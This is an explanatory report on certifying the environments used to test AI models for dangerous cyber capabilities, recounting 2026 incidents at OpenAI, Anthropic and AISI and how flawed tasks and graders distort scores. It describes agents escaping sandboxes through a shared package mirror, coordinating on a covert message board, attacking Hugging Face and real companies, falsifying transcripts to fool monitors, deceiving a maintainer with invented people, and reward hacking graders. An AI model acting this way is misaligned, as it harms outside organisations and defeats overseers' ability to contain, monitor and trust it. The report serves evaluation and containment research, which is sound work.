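# Certifying the Environments Used to Test AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities

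## What an evaluation environment is and what certifying one would mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run them too. The model usually works as an agent, issuing commands, reading the output and choosing its next step, sometimes for hours. The evaluation environment is everything around the model during the test: the isolated computers where its commands run, the software that drives it, the tasks, the grader, the supporting services, the network boundary and the logs.

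Whether an outside body should examine and certify that environment is an open question. Laboratories already examine security products under Common Criteria, an international scheme, and encryption hardware and software under FIPS 140, a US standard. Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 made the question urgent for AI. OpenAI (2026) reported that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described agents acting against real people and organisations during a test at the institute.

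### One run from start to finish

For example, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that OpenAI was running at the time, contains 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary application software, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent must turn a known flaw into a working attack that runs code with privileges the agent should not have.

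The agent starts with the program's source code and build scripts, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it does not get the patch that later fixed the flaw, because a real attacker might not have it either. The vulnerable program runs on a separate target machine, which also holds a "flag", a secret string that no legitimate request can reach. Retrieving the flag shows that the agent got unauthorised code to run. The agent can try any number of times within two hours, and if it breaks the target it can ask a controller server to reset it.

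The model only produces text. The harness is the software that gives it instructions, tools and a budget, runs the task and records the result. The model's actions take place in the sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When the model writes a request to compile a file or send bytes to the target, the harness passes the command to the sandbox and returns the output to the model as text. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model Wang and colleagues tested, repeated this loop about 225 times over 55 minutes in an average successful run.

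The harness's location affects security. In Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, the harness stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, builds its own system, Hawk, in a similar way. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a trusted "runner" that makes all calls to the model and an untrusted sandbox that holds no key to it, so an agent that takes over its sandbox can't steal a key from it. AISI's *Sandboxing*, in the Inspect documentation, warns that some tools, including web search, run outside the sandbox. Cutting the sandbox off from the network does not disconnect those tools.

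Agents also often need to install software packages to write an exploit, and these packages normally come from public servers on the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, each run had its own container and got packages through an internal mirror running JFrog's Artifactory. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache with central rules. A package mirror like this is part of the boundary because it answers requests from the sandbox and fetches from the internet. Many runs used the same mirror, so supposedly separate agents shared a component.

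The grader comes last. Wang and colleagues count a run as a success only if the agent submits the right flag and a second AI agent, acting as judge, reads the full record of the run and decides that the attack used the intended flaw and not an easier one. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks by that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. OpenAI seems to have used a different grader in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports its authors' understanding that OpenAI never implemented the judge. Two organisations can therefore report ExploitGym scores from different environments.

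### What the evaluator controls

Several parties have a hand in an environment, even when a single organisation runs it.

| Part | Role in the run | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Supplies the flawed program, the target and the flag | Benchmark authors write it; the evaluator chooses hints and defences |
| Harness | Drives the model and records the run | The evaluator, often with software from an AI developer or institute |
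| Sandbox | Carries out the agent's commands | The evaluator, on container or virtual-machine software from vendors |
| Supporting services | Provide packages and cached web pages | The evaluator configures them; vendors write the code |
| Network boundary | Determines which machines the agent can reach | The evaluator, or the task's author if the evaluator leaves it to the task |
| Grader | Decides whether the run counts as a success | Benchmark authors design it; the evaluator may change or omit parts |
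| Logs | Preserve what happened | The evaluator |
| Model and its safeguards | The thing under test | The AI developer, by agreement with an outside evaluator |

The network row shows how easily an evaluator can lose control over a sandbox's internet access. In Hawk's standard mode, the definition that comes with a task decides whether the sandbox gets access. In its strict mode, the person launching the tests decides, and Hawk refuses a task that asks for access they have not granted. Inspect generates a configuration for Docker, a common container system, that blocks all network access, but a custom configuration replaces it entirely. Unless the evaluator adds the blocking line again, Docker's default applies, which allows outbound internet access. Anyone certifying an environment would have to check the configuration in use, since a single line can determine whether the same software allows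 internet access.

The harness sets a goal but leaves the method to the agent. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) argues that this turns a test into an optimisation process. Unlike ordinary software, an agent that fails a test case redesigns its strategy and tries again. If the intended route is closed, another service, another agent or the real internet may become useful to it. Some ExploitGym tasks had no working route, and METR found that many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the flaw they were meant to exploit could not support an attack.

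### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

AI developers train released models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous use. These safeguards interfere with capability tests, because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores the same as one that cannot write it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists refusals among the things that can invalidate a result. Safeguards can also fail after release. The same playbook reports that AISI's testers found a single attack pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's protections on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. To know how much those protections matter, a developer has to measure what the model can do without them.

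Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled, under special access programmes. OpenAI ran ExploitGym in July with reduced refusals and without its production classifiers. AISI went further in the test that led to its incident. It turned off some safety filters and gave the agents open internet access, as an attacker would have.

The environment then has to provide protection that other layers normally help provide. Lu notes that in production all the controls are active and rest on earlier evidence about the system, whereas a test may involve a newly trained model of unknown ability, with some controls deliberately relaxed. Protecting the outside world then depends on the outer boundary. OpenAI concluded afterwards that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but they were not running.

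Evaluators can oversee a run and still get an honest measurement, because watching an agent from outside, unlike blocking its actions, need not change the result. Lu recommends silent monitoring, in which a monitor sends its findings to human evaluators and never to the agent, and the run stops if the outer boundary is threatened.

### Certification, accreditation and assurance

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or facility meets stated requirements. The certifying body usually relies on a testing laboratory to examine the product or facility. Accreditation is a formal statement that a laboratory is competent to carry out certain tests. The security industry also calls the laboratory's work "evaluation", so this report uses "product evaluation" for the laboratory's examination of a product and "evaluation" alone for the test of an AI model.

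An assurance level is a grade for how thoroughly someone has checked a claim, not for how much protection a product offers. Suppose the developer of one sandbox claims only that it blocks connections to the public internet, and a laboratory reads its source code and attacks it for weeks. The developer of a second sandbox claims that it also keeps parallel runs apart and withstands attacks on the operating system, but the laboratory only reads the manual. The first sandbox earns the higher level, though it may be the worse place to test a dangerous model.

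These ideas can apply to four different things, and arguments about "certified AI testing" tend to run them together.

A certificate for an environment implies nothing about the properties of the models tested in it, such as whether they lack some dangerous ability. Attesting to those properties would mean certifying the model itself. A sound environment is most necessary when testing the most dangerous models.

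Certifying the environment means attesting that a particular combination of sandbox, harness, services, grader and settings meets its requirements. Accreditation is the better word for the organisation that runs the test, and it concerns staff, procedures, independence and the working conditions the organisation secures. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point to AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to the model. Such conditions matter however good the sandbox is. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

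Competent organisations can run unsound environments. AISI had years of experience in testing frontier models, yet agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs involved in its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. The same organisation now had a different environment, so any certificate for the old one would have needed replacing.

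An individual result, such as "this model solved 157 of 898 tasks", can mislead even when the environment is sound, if the evaluator gives the model too little time or too few attempts. When AISI raised the budget on one of its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of that range. Under OpenAI's playbook, each report should state what claim the test supports, which system and harness the evaluator used, the budget, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. A certifier could vouch for the environment behind a result, but someone would still have to judge the result.

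### What a certifier could attest to

A certificate for an environment could cover three claims: that the environment keeps the model contained, that it measures what its operators say it measures, and that its records can be trusted.

Containment means that nothing the model does in the test affects systems outside the environment. AISI divides isolation into tooling (what the model can use), host (whether it can break out onto the underlying machine) and network (what it can reach), and a weakness in any of them can break containment. For instance, Hawk in its standard mode denies network access by default, but many of its containers share an operating-system kernel with the host unless someone requests a stronger barrier. Containment also depends on what the operators have allowed. METR acknowledges that its network rules do not in general stop an agent from sending data to a permitted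 host, and if an environment has open internet access, like the one in AISI's incident, no one could honestly claim that its network boundary contains the model.

A test has measurement validity if its score reflects the capability it is meant to measure. Measurement validity can conflict with containment. Hawk can give a sandbox with no network card of its own access to the whole internet by routing its outside connections through a proxy that logs each one. The proxy accepts each connection before reaching the destination, so an agent that scans a machine's ports sees all of them as open. This is harmless in a programming task, but it would invalidate a test of network reconnaissance. A laboratory that examined only containment could approve a change that makes the measurement invalid.

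Trustworthy records are the least obvious of the three, and the other two depend on them, because evaluators usually learn of an escape or a cheat by reading the logs. In July some agents worked out how to falsify this evidence, making a transcript show one command when they had run another. METR found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the about 1,300 transcripts it examined. These came only from agents that had joined an unauthorised message board, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary runs. Lu proposes keeping the recording system outside the sandbox, where agents cannot alter it, and checking controls against separately collected evidence, such as an independent trace of network traffic.

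*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats a sandbox as a bounded experiment and proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a conclusion is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. The rule is meant for claims about deployed systems, many of them robots, but it also applies to capability evaluations. A capability score needs a valid measurement and honest records. Good containment protects people outside the sandbox, but it doesn't make the score more accurate, so it can't make up for a weakness in either.

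### Whether such a scheme exists

As of December 2026, no published scheme appears to certify evaluation environments for AI models. Lu's November article mentions official guidance from three US agencies on incident readiness and from Australia on testing environments, but no certification. The Australian guidance, the Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), covers the tests at issue here, in which evaluators reduce or disable a model's safeguards. It uses "AI testing harness" for the controls, monitoring and infrastructure together, which is close to what "evaluation environment" means here. In Britain, AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to mandate requirements, though it hopes that best practice could later inform formal standards.

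Lu proposes that teams sharing an environment should also share the evidence about its controls, which is the closest these documents come to a case for certification. If someone has already assessed those controls rigorously and the findings still apply, a new team could check only what differs in its own setup. Lu leaves it to future research to work out how a team would know that the findings still apply.

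## How evaluation environments failed to contain models in 2026

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against outside organisations without permission. All three were testing hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off, but their environments failed for different reasons. At OpenAI, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a service that many runs shared, weeks after staff had seen warnings. Anthropic and a contractor misunderstood each other about whether a test environment could reach the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that treating the three incidents as the same would lead to the wrong remedies.

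### Warnings at OpenAI from May to July

The first signs appeared during training, two months before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on internet files the agent had no permitted way to reach. The agent kept trying and attempted to break into the package mirror. It failed, but it left a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload a file it was missing. More agents found notes like this and added their own, using the mirror as an improvised message board. OpenAI had given them a shared login to the mirror, so they could do this without exploiting a security flaw.

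Some agents also reached Hugging Face in May. One used a publicly exposed user login to search for a missing file. On 26 May, other agents in unrelated research used exposed logins to create material on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking that activity to the July intrusion.

By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet from runs that were supposed to have no internet access. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. METR found that agents were still exchanging messages through the mirror a month later.

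On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the mirror. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and the activity continued until it overloaded the mirror late on 4 July.

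In the second investigation, responders found evidence that agents had administrator-level control. OpenAI took the mirror offline on 5 July, eight days after the decision to let the run continue. Over the next day or so, it removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the functions known to be vulnerable and restricted the requests that agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog, the mirror software's developer, on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

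OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The repair addressed one flaw, but many agents still shared a service that could fetch content from the internet.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The new ExploitGym runs used tens of thousands of agents powered by several models, two of which took part in the intrusion. One was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was running without its cyber classifiers. According to METR, the research model powered about 95% of the agents involved in the intrusion.

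On 8 July, one day after testing resumed, agents built a new message board in the mirror and got back onto the internet. On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through the mirror, using a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just repaired.

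By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had joined the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved in any of OpenAI's internal attempts, though those 198 made up only 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. METR's report estimates that a higher share of targets, 30–40%, are impossible to exploit as intended. The difference may come from scoring, because without ExploitGym's judge, a flag that an agent obtained in some unintended way could count as a solution.

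OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. To measure the models' maximum ability, it had set some budgets far above those in its public products.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 11 and 13 July and took full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-equivalent access to a cluster of machines. They went from running code on a single machine to having high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

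The agents did little damage compared with the access they had gained. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* relays Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, apparently all related to ExploitGym or CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or published software.

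Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), it reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, and announced it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and connected the two cases on 20 July. This was twelve days after agents regained internet access and seven days after the last reported activity inside Hugging Face.

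OpenAI then looked for similar cases in its past training and evaluation runs. Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties and was still reviewing the runs. The cases ranged from agents bypassing access controls to agents posting unwanted material on other people's sites, and the Hugging Face intrusion remained the most severe.

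### The open connection at Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day, staff had identified three incidents across six runs, all in environments supplied by Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

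Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The prompt said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it. The models found the connection and used it against real organisations without having to escape from the test environment.

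In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

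When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed the activity.

The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR. They included a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. SecurityWeek identifies Irregular as the partner in that case too. An environment with this kind of fault had therefore been in use for about six months before anyone noticed.

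Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. This process found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is fairly good evidence that there were no other cases of the same kind, though it depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another. In a separate test, some of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

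Because the fault had occurred in four different test scenarios from the same supplier, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the case as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. This fairly describes how the models got onto the internet, but it doesn't explain why they carried on once they were there.

### AISI's decision to allow internet access

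AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated computer network for hacking tests, with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and did not expect them to use the connection to target real people.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

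In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's other systems. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

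AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions. Staff shut down all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran. AISI made the incident public on 4 August, according to Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026).

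### Which controls failed

| Kind of failure | Incident | Control that failed | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw in a shared service | OpenAI, July | Separation between runs; network boundary | Alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| Misunderstanding between two organisations | Anthropic and Irregular, from January | Checking the network configuration before testing | Reviews of old transcripts |
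| Deliberate design decision | AISI, July | Limits on internet use; reassessment of an accepted risk | General security monitoring |
| Slow recognition of warnings | OpenAI, May to July | Escalation of alerts; authority to stop a test | Investigation after the intrusion |

The unknown flaw would have been the hardest problem for an inspector to catch, since nobody had reported it. OpenAI could still have limited what agents could do with it. The mirror supplied packages to the sandboxes, carried messages between runs and gave agents a way past the network boundary, so agents that compromised this one service got around several protections at once. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls.

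The fault at Irregular was much easier to find. Anthropic lists carefully checking every internet path before a test as one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents. But someone had to do that check, and each company apparently had a different understanding of how the environment worked. AISI's network, by contrast, did what AISI had configured it to do, so checking the settings against the test plan would have found nothing wrong.

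OpenAI's weeks of warnings belong in a separate row because the monitoring tools produced alerts and people saw them. In June, they even identified the message board. But they did not understand how serious it was, and they had no rule requiring them to stop the run regardless.

In all three sets of incidents, monitoring failed to stop agents before they acted against outsiders. All three also involved difficult or impossible tasks. At OpenAI, the unsolved tasks dominated the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. At least two of the Anthropic incidents began when Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target, and the early Opus 4.6 model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks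 without a safe exit" among the factors that help explain its case. Some AISI agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks do not explain all of the misbehavior. But broken tasks seem to make agents more likely to test the environment's boundary, so task design affects containment as well as measurement.

### How far the models were to blame

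Both AI developers first emphasised the environment and later put more of the blame on their models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue, but has since concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned" strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

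OpenAI's August technical report called the Hugging Face attack an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The attack was unusual in scale, but the dozens of notifications that followed in September suggest that less severe misconduct was fairly common in OpenAI's research environment.

Anthropic changed its position more explicitly. In July it said the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. On 9 September it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It had found recklessness in the models, as well as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

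Its main evidence came from rerunning the models from various points in the original transcripts after editing the information they saw. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. In July Anthropic had mentioned the internal research model that stopped of its own accord as a reason for cautious optimism, but that model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

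Two further experiments found large differences in harmful behavior, one from changing the model and the other from changing the setup around it. Anthropic put several models into the same simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that using the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

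Neither result is certain to carry over to real incidents. OpenAI describes some of this work as preliminary. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in follow-up work on AISI's incident because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested.

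The model and the environment were also related causes, because a flawed training environment helped produce a model that was more likely to attack a flawed testing environment. OpenAI had trained its research model while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through the mirror. Its later review found that probing of off-limits infrastructure increased over part of that model's training, and that agents were sometimes rewarded for it.

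The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's investigation, which two METR researchers carried out with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, but the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. This casts doubt on whether clearer instructions would be enough, although Anthropic suggested they might have been in at least some of its own cases.

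OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. But METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many already believed their tasks had no solution.

METR's investigation cannot establish how far the environment was at fault, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the research model themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR has also agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. METR does not appear to have published a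 report from that investigation as of early December 2026.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations General Assembly, published its assessment of the OpenAI case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel worked from the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so its assessment adds a judgement rather than independent evidence. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

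Some critics think talk of misbehaving models lets companies off too lightly. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators should focus on how OpenAI designed the environment and what its managers decided. Recorded Future, a security company, calls the incident a governance failure and notes that most of the agents' methods were already known from human attacks. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

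The timeline supports these critics on at least one point. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing the mirror, and they could have stopped the run. Letting it continue might have been harmless with better-behaved models, but OpenAI was running the evaluation to find out what an unreleased model could do. Anthropic has revised its view of Claude but still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. AISI concludes that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and should decide in advance how far it could get.

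## How a flawed environment gives a wrong measurement

An environment can keep a model fully contained and still mismeasure what the model can do. A score that is too low is the more dangerous mistake, because a developer may then release a capable model with safeguards meant for a weaker one. A score that is too high can lead a developer to hold back a useful model, or lead defenders to prepare for the wrong threat.

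*Best Practice* is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It distinguishes measurement validity, which it calls construct validity, from external validity, which is whether a test's results hold in real-world conditions. A hacking test lacks construct validity if its grader is faulty, and even with a perfect grader it may lack external validity if the simulated network has no defenders.

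### Broken tasks

A task is broken if a model with the right ability would still fail it. A file may be missing, a service may crash at random, or the grader may require a detail that isn't in the instructions. OpenAI says in its playbook for outside evaluators that broken tasks are common enough to count as a standard risk.

One well-documented case is SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, which OpenAI used to help track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous. In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the tasks. It discarded 68% of them, mostly because the instructions were too vague or the tests could reject a correct fix. GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original tasks, but 33% of the 500 that OpenAI kept. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned those 500 tasks too, after re-examining 138 that models often failed and finding flaws in 59% of them.

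Broken tasks can change a safety decision. Suppose a test has 200 hacking tasks, and a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least half. A model can solve 60% of tasks that work properly, but 40 of the tasks are broken and impossible to solve. It solves 60% of the other 160, which is 96. Its score is 96 out of 200, or 48%, so the developer releases it without the stronger safeguards.

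Graders can also be wrong in the other direction and accept anything the model submits. If *p* is the share of sound tasks the model can solve, *b* the share of broken tasks and *g* the share where the grader accepts anything, the expected score is *p*(1 − *b* − *g*) + *g*. This assumes that the faults are spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. The following figures are invented too:

| True ability (*p*) | Broken tasks (*b*) | Tasks where anything passes (*g*) | Score | Result at a 50% threshold |
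|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% | Correctly above |
| 60% | 10% | 0% | 54% | Correctly above |
| 60% | 20% | 0% | 48% | Wrongly below |
| 40% | 0% | 20% | 52% | Wrongly above |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 56% | Correctly above, by luck |

If the threshold is *T* and no grading is lenient, the score drops below the threshold once the share of broken tasks exceeds 1 − *T*/*p*. For the model in the example, that share is one task in six. A model that could solve 90% of the sound tasks would stay above the threshold until 44% of all tasks were broken. Faults therefore matter most for models close to the threshold, where the decision is already hard.

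Making the test larger reduces random error but doesn't correct for broken tasks. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, and quadrupling the number of tasks would halve it. But if the same share of the new tasks were broken, the score would still be 12 points too low.

Impossible tasks can greatly lower a model's score. Claude Mythos Preview solved 17% of the tasks in ExploitGym, but if 30–40% of them are impossible, as METR estimated, it solved 25–29% of the rest.

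### Answers within reach and graders that accept wrong work

Models can also get credit without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference was probably because o3 could read the scoring code in RE-Bench. In one run, METR asked o3 to make a program faster, but o3 instead found the correct answer the scoring program had already computed and returned it.

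Agents can also find answers in a project's files or online. OpenAI's playbook mentions hidden answer files and code repositories whose history contains the real fix. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found agents looking up published walkthroughs of hacking challenges. An agent that finds a walkthrough may score highly on a challenge it could not solve on its own.

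In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an early systematic check for these faults, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had tasks that were impossible or open to shortcuts, and seven had graders that could misjudge the result. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, because some tasks had no valid solution and the grader accepted an empty response. Another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, left its test files where an agent could overwrite them and score 100% without solving anything. Zhu and colleagues estimated that faults like these could make a score wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. They turned their findings into a checklist, and applying it to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

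The agents in that audit are long out of date, but evaluations still credit newer agents with successes they didn't legitimately achieve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.4's time horizon at first appeared to be about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking.

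The lower figure is the better estimate of what GPT-5.4 had demonstrated, but it may understate what the model could do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have succeeded without it. The cleanest solution is to close the shortcut and run the task again, though this takes longer than correcting the score.

### Tools and budgets that hide ability

Weak tools or a small budget can also lower a score. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. One elicitation technique is compaction, in which the harness condenses the record of a long run so that the model retains the important parts. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks with compaction, so a harness without it would have understated the model's hacking ability.

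Token budgets matter at least as much, as AISI found when it raised its limit tenfold. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the network AISI reported on in December 2026, used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million would have cut off at least half the runs before they succeeded, unless the model had found a way to use fewer tokens.

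A low success rate can be misleading too. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, an easier simulated network. An attacker who could keep trying at no extra risk would need about three or four attempts on average to succeed. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators also report the expected cost of each success.

The International Network warns that evaluators trying to improve elicitation can tune a setup so closely to a particular test that the score overstates the model's general ability. For dangerous capabilities, though, too little elicitation is usually the greater concern, because attackers will tune their own setups.

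### A router error in AISI's hardest test

Zero Energy shows how a mistake in a well-contained environment can make a test easier. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the network had no deliberately planted way in. The agent started on a machine with network access but had no login for the company's systems. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for an administrator account that controlled the research systems.

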